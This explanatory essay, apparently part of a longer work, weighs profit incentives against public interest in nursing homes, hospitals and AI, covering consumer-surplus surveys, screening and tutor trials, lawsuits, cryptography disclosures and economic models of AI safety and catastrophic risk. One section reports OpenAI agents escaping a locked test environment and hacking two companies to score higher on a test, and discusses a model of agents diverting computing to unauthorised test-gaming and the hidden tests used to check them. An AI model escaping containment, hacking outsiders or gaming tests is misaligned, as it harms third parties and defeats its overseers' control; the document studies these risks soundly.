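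In the model, private services are always cheaper than public ones but may be either better or worse. They can be better because the contractor always has at least as much reason as the employee to improve quality. The model also assumes an honest government. Hart and his colleagues note that corrupt politicians may privatise too much, because they can collect bribes from the buyers, while politicians who want the support of public-sector unions may privatise too little.

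In this model, the contractor and the employee have the same motive, which is to earn as much as they can for as little effort as possible. They behave differently only because the contractor can cut quality without permission.

Competition can remove the problem. If buyers can judge quality for themselves and choose among many suppliers, a contractor who lowers quality has to accept a lower price. He then bears the loss from lower quality himself, so he makes the best choice for society. Hart and colleagues think buyers can judge most goods well enough for this, and plausibly schools, but probably not health care.

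### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are a good test because much of their quality is hidden. Residents may be too ill or confused to complain, and their families see only what happens during visits. In the United States, public insurance also pays for much of the care, so a home that spends less on nurses can often keep the difference.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, used Medicare patient records to compare nursing homes before and after private-equity firms bought them. These firms usually borrow heavily to buy businesses and aim to sell them at a profit within several years, so they have a strong reason to raise earnings quickly.

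Healthier or sicker patients might have chosen the homes that private equity bought, which would have distorted the comparison. To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used patients' tendency to choose a home near where they live. Someone who lives close to a private-equity home is more likely to end up in one, whatever their health.

They estimated that going to a private-equity home raised short-stay patients' risk of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by about 10%. If 150 of every 1,000 such patients would have died anyway, a 10% increase means 15 more deaths. They estimated about 20,000 additional deaths over the twelve years they studied. After private-equity firms bought them, homes employed fewer nursing staff and spent more on interest, rent and fees to their owners. In the version published in 2024, the estimated increase in mortality was 11%.

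The result depends heavily on the method. Private-equity homes admitted lower-risk patients, so the increase in deaths appears only after the correction based on distance. If people who lived near these homes were more likely to die for some other reason, such as worse local hospitals, the estimate would be too high. The estimate also applies only to short stays. In a separate comparison of nursing homes early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Braun and colleagues (2020) found that private-equity homes had similar staffing, infections and deaths to other homes.

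The study is also limited as evidence about profit, because about 70% of American nursing homes are run for profit, so most of the homes in the comparison already had owners who wanted to make money. The extra deaths seem to come from stronger, shorter-term incentives combined with debt, not from the profit motive alone.

### Hospitals

Hospital patients can't easily judge their treatment either, yet ownership seems to matter less there. In *Hospital Ownership and Cost and Quality of Care*, Sloan, Picone and colleagues (2001) followed Medicare patients hospitalized for a broken hip, stroke, coronary heart disease or heart failure. Patients at for-profit and non-profit hospitals had about the same survival rates, physical and mental functioning, and ability to keep living at home, but for-profit hospitals cost Medicare more over the first six months.

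One likely reason is that doctors make many of the important decisions in both kinds of hospital. They have their own reputations and licences to protect, and patients can sue them. An owner who wanted to save money by treating stroke patients worse would need the doctors to cooperate. A nursing home depends more on low-paid staff, and when a frail resident dies it is often hard to tell whether better care would have made a difference.

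The similarity may also arise partly because competition made the non-profit hospitals worse. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that intense competition does not change how profitable suppliers behave but may lower the standards of non-profits. The hospital study cannot show which explanation is right.

### When does the motive carry information?

Distrust is most useful where a supplier can gain by cutting quality and expects to get away with it. Suppose a firm can save *s* now by making its product less safe. There is a chance *q* that someone will trace the harm back to the firm, which would then lose *L* in sales, fines and damages after *T* years. At a discount rate *r*, a firm that cares only about money will cut safety if:

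*s* > *qL*/(1 + *r*)^*T*

Suppose a firm can save £10 million by cutting safety, would lose £50 million if caught, and discounts future losses at 10% a year. If it has a 50% chance of being caught within a year, the expected loss is worth £22.7 million today, and even an owner who cares only about profit will keep the product safe. If the chance is 20% and the harm takes twenty years to appear, the expected loss is worth only £1.5 million. That owner will then cut safety, while one who also cares about the victims may not.

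A buyer learns almost nothing from an owner's motive when greedy and kind owners would act the same way, but a good deal when they would act differently. The motive is informative when quality is hidden, harm appears late, and the firm is unlikely to face legal penalties or damage to its reputation. OxyContin met these conditions for years, and the safety of an AI system may meet them too. A restaurant that serves bad food mostly does not, because its customers notice at once and can eat somewhere else.

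People who distrust all profitable companies equally apply a sensible rule far too widely. They will be too suspicious of a restaurant, and may be too trusting of a non-profit that has its own reasons to hide bad results. The rule also fails when nobody suspects the harm, as with the arsenic in Bangladesh's wells.

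## What has AI built for profit delivered so far?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot soon competed with it. Most users pay nothing, so sales figures show little of what they gain, and economists have had to ask them how much they value the tools.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the consumer surplus from chatbots in the United States. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each user saw one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

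Fewer people refuse as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, which can be written as:

Share who refuse an offer of *p* dollars = 1/(1 + (*p*/*m*)^*b*)

Here *m* is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and *b* measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under the curve from $0 to $500 gives the mean payment that users would need. Multiplying that mean by the number of users and by 12 gives the yearly surplus, which for March 2026 is $124.50 × 115 million × 12, or about $172 billion.

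| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment needed for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed for a month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| American adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Yearly total, using the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly total, using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, without explaining the difference.

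A later survey, which Nguyen describes in *What is generative AI worth?*, put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the recent growth came from new users. That average was no more than $124.50, so there must have been at least 122 million users.

### A minority of users accounts for most of the value

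stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, a critical blog post, argues that the $172 billion is five to ten times too high, partly because the median gives only $16 billion. But a median is the wrong number for calculating a total. If nine people value a tool at $1 each and one values it at $991, together they value it at $1,000, although the median is $1.

The gap between the mean and the median shows that a minority of users accounts for most of the total surplus. A curve that matches both published figures for March 2026 has a *b* of about 0.41. On that curve, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 account for more than 90% of the surplus.

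The estimate therefore depends heavily on how accurately these enthusiasts answered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that 12% of respondents refused even $500, so capping values at $500 may understate the total. But the matching curve implies that about 17% would refuse $500, so it may overstate the highest values.

Nobody in the survey had to give up a chatbot, and people tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. stevenc81 cites a review of many goods in which the ratio of the first amount to the second averaged about seven. Dividing by seven would reduce the $172 billion to about $25 billion. That is probably too low, because the average includes things such as clean air, for which the gap is much wider than for ordinary purchases.

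The blog post also cites the roughly 94% of ChatGPT users who do not pay for the $20-a-month version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can keep using the free version, so turning down the upgrade shows only that the extra features are not worth $20 a month to them.

The survey may also count social pressure as a benefit. Someone may ask for a lot of money to give up AI mainly because classmates or colleagues would still have it, like the students who wanted TikTok gone but would not quit unless others did too. The surplus is probably at least in the tens of billions of dollars a year, but the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

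### Comparing users' gains with company revenue

The best comparison of users' gains with companies' revenue is for 2024. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI that year. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion of American revenue from it, or about $1 for every $14 that users gained.

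The 2026 paper instead mentions worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025, a number based on a forecast. Dividing an American surplus by worldwide revenue would overstate the companies' share, because it would count what foreign users paid but not what they gained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the $14.2 billion only as an upper limit on American revenue.

Revenue also has to cover computer chips, electricity and staff before any of it becomes profit, and OpenAI was still losing money in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their result with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a few per cent of an innovation's value, but Nordhaus measured profit above the normal return.

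A company's losses also reduce the net social effect. Suppose a user would need to be paid $11 a month to give up a free chatbot that costs its maker $8 a month to run. In the identity S = p + u − h, u is 11 and p is −8, so the net effect is $3 a month before subtracting any harm. The other $8 of the user's benefit is a transfer from investors, who hope to earn it back later through subscriptions, advertising or sales to businesses.

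Revenue has risen quickly since then. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Much of that comes from businesses and from outside the United States, so it can't be directly compared with the $183 billion that American users gained. stevenc81 makes a similar mistake in comparing consumer surplus with business spending, since a survey of individual users mostly misses the benefits that businesses buy AI for.

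### Breast cancer screening

Randomised trials can measure what AI does, whereas surveys show what people think it is worth to them. In Sweden, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women having breast X-rays into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, which is the usual practice there. In the other, Transpara, commercial software made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

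Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using the AI software caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the software cut their reading workload by 44%.

Screening found 338 cancers with the AI software and 262 without it, in groups of almost the same size. Doctors later diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% difference that could be due to chance.

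The software helped find 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 may have become dangerous years later, so finding them early could save lives. Others may never have caused trouble, and treating them would do harm. The trial has not yet shown whether the software reduces deaths.

Public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the trial. A hospital cannot easily tell how many cancers a program will miss, and the company selling it has little reason to publicise a bad result. Independent trials therefore make it harder to profit from poor software.

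### AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had conflicting results. In Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor in lessons led by teachers. After eight weeks, their maths scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher than those of pupils without it. That gain is more than a year's typical progress there and would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained most.

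In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a free learning website. Versions with and without an AI tutor produced similar small gains. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence of how well it would work with regular use.

An AI tutor seems to have lowered grades at an American university. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course and report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would take an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves, but the fall in grades does not establish the reason.

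The trials do not necessarily contradict one another, because they differed in students' ages, how teachers used the tutors and how researchers measured learning. They also do not support the idea that a commercial tutor must be worse than a charitable one. Google's product had a better result than that of Khan Academy, a non-profit, and the best overall, though Google's own AI laboratory reported it.

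### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has produced benefits that few of its users pay for. Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the chain's building blocks.

In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded research centre, opened a free database of DeepMind's predictions of protein shapes. A year later it had more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. Biologists can look up a protein's likely shape in seconds and use it to plan experiments. However, some predictions are unreliable, and developing a new medicine takes much more than knowing a protein's shape.

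Public science made AlphaFold possible. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that researchers around the world had worked out and placed in a free archive. In 2021, a University of Washington team released a similar program, RoseTTAFold, using ideas DeepMind had outlined publicly. Biologists would probably have had good predictions eventually without DeepMind, so its main contribution was to provide them sooner, along with a huge free database.

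AlphaFold 3, launched in 2024, was more useful for designing drugs than the previous version, and DeepMind kept more control over it. By then, Google's parent company had set up a drug-discovery business, Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a restricted website. It released the code later that year but did not allow commercial use.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states have the same lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages.

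The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing and of creating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that hacked into other companies. The states blame a reckless pursuit of profit, and Idaho wrote that OpenAI's revenues "have come at great cost to the public" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

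In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, though "no system can be perfect". It also called for policies that cover the whole AI industry. All the incidents in the complaints may have happened before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. But Fortune also reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

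The states still have to prove these allegations. Even if every incident happened as they describe, the incidents alone could not show how much harm ChatGPT has done overall. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At the world's average rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly 100,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

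If ChatGPT raised that rate by 1%, it would cause about 1,000 deaths a year, but it could also prevent as many if it persuaded enough people to seek help. Chat records may show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, which is what matters to a bereaved family and often to a court. To estimate the total effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use it.

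### Missing white-collar jobs

AI may also be harming people who have never used it, by reducing the number of white-collar jobs. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

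The shortfall comes from companies not hiring people rather than from layoffs. This makes the losses hard to see, because counts of layoffs don't include graduates who never get a first job.

The report names AI as a possible cause, but AI is unlikely to have started the decline, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes how technologies with many uses usually improve and become cheaper before firms adopt them widely, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that. Even in December 2024, only about 30% of American workers used AI tools like ChatGPT, according to a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

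Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic are other plausible causes of the decline. AI could still have made the decline longer or deeper as more firms adopted it. A better test would compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it cannot, in the same industries and years. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate.

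If AI is responsible for some of the missing jobs, those losses count in h, as the small tomato growers' losses do, even if customers gain more from cheaper services.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models.

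The discovery is dual-use. An engineer can use it to decide which systems to replace, and a criminal or foreign spy might use it to read private data. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before AI found them, but they were much less dangerous while nobody knew about them.

The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, that they had reported them to the US government, and that the public faced no immediate threat. They said the weaknesses do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

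OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the weaknesses break any of the algorithms completely or only make them somewhat less secure.

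Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Because the work was published, other researchers can check it, which outsiders cannot do with the December findings.

The discovery has some independent confirmation. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid, and confirmed that it concerns algorithms in use. The centre had learned of it from the US government through classified channels.

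The partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Two days later the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even experts struggled to judge the danger, while cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity firms rose sharply.

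Secrecy probably gives defenders some extra time, but nobody knows how much. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group might well do the same. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption standards will not protect the copies they have already taken.

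The discovery's value to the public will depend largely on how quickly other organisations replace their old systems. Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030, about three and a half years after OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish migrating their own.

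## Where do private and public interests diverge in building AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on encryption themselves, so they had their own reasons to want the weaknesses they found in it fixed. Private and public interests often coincide like this, because a company whose product works badly loses customers. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly customers switch on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' AI models. A leading model's share of programming work there halved about every nine weeks as developers moved to newer models. In health and trivia, where buyers were less sensitive to a model's ability, halving took about four times as long.

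This pressure applies to qualities that buyers notice. Buyers often cannot tell how safe an AI system is, and some of the people it harms may never have bought anything from its maker.

### Who pays for safety training?

A company that builds an AI model often sells access to other companies, which build products on top of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines who has a reason to make those products safe. In the paper's economic model, one provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can prevent some accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training suits its business better but helps no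 other agency.

With D units of useful safety data, an agency's cost per sale is:

cost = c₀ + b/D^β

Here c₀ is the cost with perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents with very little training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The agency keeps collecting data until the last unit costs as much as it saves. If each unit costs λ, and A is the profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by £1, it stops at:

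D = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals and takes some of their customers. Part of A is therefore profit that only moves between agencies, so safety is worth more to one agency than to the industry as a whole. The ratio is (2 + *s*(*n* − 2))/(2 − *s*) for *n* agencies whose products have a similarity of *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. For five agencies with a similarity of 0.8, it is 3.7. If β is 0.5, each agency then collects about 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's total profit.

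A level of safety higher than the industry would like may still be too low for the public, so Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises profits plus consumers' gains from trade. In the same example, the agencies exceed this level by about 12%, but three agencies with a similarity of 0.5 would fall about 11% short. This measure of welfare omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which is part of h in the identity S = p + u − h. Some of the apparent excess safety may therefore be worth having.

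The provider is more likely to do too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost it £6 million and be worth £2 million to each of five agencies, or £10 million in total. The provider has to pay for the training before it negotiates its fees. If it then gets half of the £10 million, it loses £1 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would all be better off if they shared the cost, but each negotiates separately.

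The shortfall can be larger than the provider's share of the gain suggests. Suppose the usefulness of its data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount collected, and the agencies also do some training themselves. A provider that captures half of the gain then collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

Stronger competition between the agencies does not always help either, because it can reduce each agency's profits so much that it gains less from preventing accidents. In this model, a legal minimum level of safety would never reduce safety training, but a very strict one could make the product unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market.

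All of this concerns fairly small accidents, such as toxic replies and bad advice; Tsoy excludes catastrophes. The agencies invest in safety only because accidents drive away customers or lead to fines, so they lose that incentive when nobody can trace an accident to the product.

### Misaligned agents and prices

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its owner wants. It was also an externality, because OpenAI's test harmed other companies.

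Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices can keep such behaviour in check. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines an economy of many small firms. Each gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses an amount *a* for useful work and diverts the rest, *d*, to a task its owner never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It chooses *d* to maximise:

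*k* × profit + ψ log(1 + *d*/*d*₀)

The first term is the firm's profit, multiplied by the share *k* that it expects to keep after any disaster. The second is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. A higher ψ means a more misaligned agent, and because of the logarithm, each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score.

Falling wages discourage diversion. If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable. In one of Pinter's examples, halving the useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit of it by about 74%, so agents would lose more profit by diverting the rest. Lower wages have this effect only because the agent's goal includes profit, and an agent whose only goal was its test score would not respond.

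A shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely they are to cause a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores. An agent that expects a disaster therefore has less reason to do useful work, and the capacity it diverts makes the disaster more likely.

Expectations can then confirm themselves. In the same example, where a disaster would destroy 99% of output, the economy could settle at any of three levels of diversion:

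| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

The agents are equally misaligned in all three rows, and only their expectations differ. The middle row is unstable because a small error in their expectations would lead them away from it.

### The risk that investors ignore

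People who invest in AI capacity add to a shared risk but bear only part of the expected cost. Suppose an extra data centre raises the chance of a £100 billion disaster by 0.001 percentage points. The expected cost to society is £1 million. If 1,000 firms would share the loss equally, the firm that builds the data centre bears only £1,000 of that cost. Its owners may therefore ignore the risk they add, even if they know exactly how dangerous the economy is.

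Pinter identifies two further costs that firms ignore. The extra risk makes useful work less attractive to every other firm's agents, and when all firms expand together, they bid up wages, which weakens the restraint on diversion.

In an economy with one industry, these effects lead to too much investment, provided the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity. Measured in units of welfare, the last bit of capacity costs them 0.200 but benefits society by only 0.141. The best amount would be about 0.86 units.

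With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software and the other makes devices that need software. Adding AI capacity to the device industry produces more devices, which makes software scarcer and raises its price, so software agents gain more from useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Expanding the device industry reduces diversion in software by more than it increases diversion in devices, so the market invests too little in devices and still too much in software.

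A tax on AI capacity could therefore help or hurt, depending on which industry is taxed. In the example, a small tax on the software industry's capacity raises welfare, while a small tax on the device industry's capacity lowers it. Taxing both equally raises welfare because the gain in software is larger than the loss in devices. If consumers can easily replace one product with the other, there is no longer a case for expanding the device industry's capacity.

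Firms could also spend more on checking their agents' work, for instance with hidden tests. In the model, a small shift of spending from new capacity to checking raises welfare. But more checking does not always raise welfare, because useful work expands, wages rise and the restraint on diversion weakens.

To estimate roughly how large these effects might be, Pinter asked four AI models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) for three sets of plausible numbers each for the one-industry economy. Their central answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a disaster would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. At those values, the shared risk adds little to diversion, and the economy cannot settle at a much worse level.

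These numbers are weak evidence. The AI models generated the low rate of diversion, so the calculation could hardly have produced a high one. They also generated 36 other scenarios, and in two of those the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. Pinter chose the numbers in the two-industry example to show that underinvestment is possible, so the example can't show how common underinvestment is.

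### Do companies spend too much on better models?

Competing companies could waste money taking one another's customers. Zhang and Zhang found that a typical leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its initial rise, and 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

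But a better model also gives users benefits that its maker cannot charge for. Companies invest too much in capability if the profit they take from rivals is larger than the benefit they fail to capture. With ordinary profit-maximising prices, the ratio of the first to the second depends only on market shares:

(1 − *s*₀ − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the company's share of the market and *s*₀ is the share of alternatives outside the main race, chiefly models that anyone can download. With *s* at 0.27 and *s*₀ at 0.19, the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. For every £1 of benefit that users get without paying, the company takes 74p of profit from its rivals. Because the ratio is below 1, this estimate implies that companies invest too little in capability. Other assumptions about how buyers respond to prices gave ratios between 0.15 and 0.89.

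This agrees with what Bloom and his colleagues found for company research in general, where the gains to others outweighed the losses to rivals. But Zhang and Zhang count only the gains and losses of AI companies and their customers. They estimate that a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the company, so one that earned its maker £100 million would be worth £117 million to society before counting harm to outsiders. If it also did more than £17 million of such harm, for instance by making cyberattacks easier, the company would have too much reason to build it.

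Fast competition also discourages caution. A company that held back a finished model for twelve weeks while its rivals kept releasing theirs might launch with roughly half the market share it could have had. If every company waited twelve weeks, none would fall behind the others.

### Harm too large to pay for

Courts can make companies pay for the harm they do, but only up to what the companies own. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award against it.

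Suppose an AI company is worth £10 billion, and there is a 1% chance that its next model will cause £1 trillion of damage. A £1 billion precaution would remove the danger. The expected damage is £10 billion, so for society the precaution is well worth the money. But the company can lose at most £10 billion, so its own expected loss is only £100 million. If it cares only about money, it will save the £1 billion and take the risk.

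The limit also makes dangerous businesses too attractive to their owners, who keep the profits if things go well but leave victims with most of the losses if they go badly. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and charge accordingly. But no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to award damages. Shavell's argument therefore supports safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

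The people who run AI companies have personal reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they and their families would suffer from it too. But each of them would bear a tiny part of the total harm, while a successful model could make them very rich.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Even a society that took every cost into account might accept some risk of catastrophe in return for faster growth. The economist Charles Jones (2024) calculated how much in *The AI Dilemma*. In the simplest version, AI makes people's consumption grow by a rate *g* each year, but there is also a yearly chance δ that it kills everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to keep using it. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks in the way economists often assume (logarithmic utility), the best choice is:

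*T* = 1/δ − 6/*g*

With growth of 10% and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would have been one in three. With a 2% yearly risk, *T* would be 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should not use AI at all.

The answer is just as sensitive to how much people value becoming richer. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that a rich person gains much less from another 10%, society stops after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones finds that society would accept considerably more risk if AI also helped to cure diseases, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not lose value as people get richer.

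Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that models like this one reduce a good life to consumption and survival. They leave out people's relationships, their control over their own lives and how fairly a society shares its wealth. Adding these could change the answer in either direction.

Jones's calculation is about what everyone should choose together. In practice a few companies make the choice, and their investors receive a far larger share of the profit than of any harm. If one company is willing to run a 2% risk and the others only 1%, everyone lives with the higher risk.

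### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude that when a technology's dangers become clearer over time, society should adopt it slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety accumulates. The main reason is that some industries may be unable to give up a technology once they depend on it.

Suppose a technology whose adoption can't be undone has a 90% chance of being safe and worth £100 billion, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and costing £500 billion. Adopting it now is worth £90 billion − £50 billion, or £40 billion on average. Waiting a year to find out whether it is safe reduces the benefit by £10 billion if it is, and avoids the whole loss if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 90% of £90 billion, or £81 billion on average.

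Suppose society could abandon a dangerous technology after losing only £25 billion. Adopting it immediately would then be worth £90 billion − £2.5 billion, or £87.5 billion, which is better than waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, faster progress makes mistakes more harmful. Companies that do not pay for all the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. A single rule for every industry would help but usually not be enough, since the danger and the difficulty of reversing course vary by industry.

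The argument for delay depends on researchers learning something while they wait. If they can discover an AI system's dangers only through wide use, a year of waiting costs £10 billion and they learn nothing from it. They would learn more from a limited release in industries that could easily stop using the system.

### Does the historical record still apply?

Most harmful inventions of the past left people time to respond. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol, though it took decades. Lawsuits, research and regulation came after the damage had begun, and could work only because there was still a society to carry them out. After an AI catastrophe, there might not be a society able to do so.

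History is also a biased guide to the worst risks, because nobody would be alive to study a technology that had killed everyone. Even for disasters that leave survivors, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If each of 100 past technologies had an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, there would be about a 37% chance that none did.

The history of industrial invention still shows which incentives lead to harm. A company that doesn't pay for damage has less reason to prevent it, whether or not the damage is reversible. The benefits of innovation as a whole have been many times greater than the losses from its failures, but this may not hold for AI, because that average comes from failures that people survived.

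People who favour faster development reply that delay also leads to deaths and lost income. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the point about deaths in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing down. He writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths. The world has about eight billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if we counted future generations, or if most of the six million were very old and had few years left to gain.

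If AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would also leave people about 7% poorer at every later date for as long as the faster growth lasted. These are large losses, but they count against a delay only if AI would bring such benefits. People who expect AI to be powerful enough to cure most diseases also have more reason to expect it to be dangerous.

The assumption that waiting makes AI safer is the weaker part of the case for delay, because a pause by careful companies could let careless ones catch up.

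### Calls to slow down together

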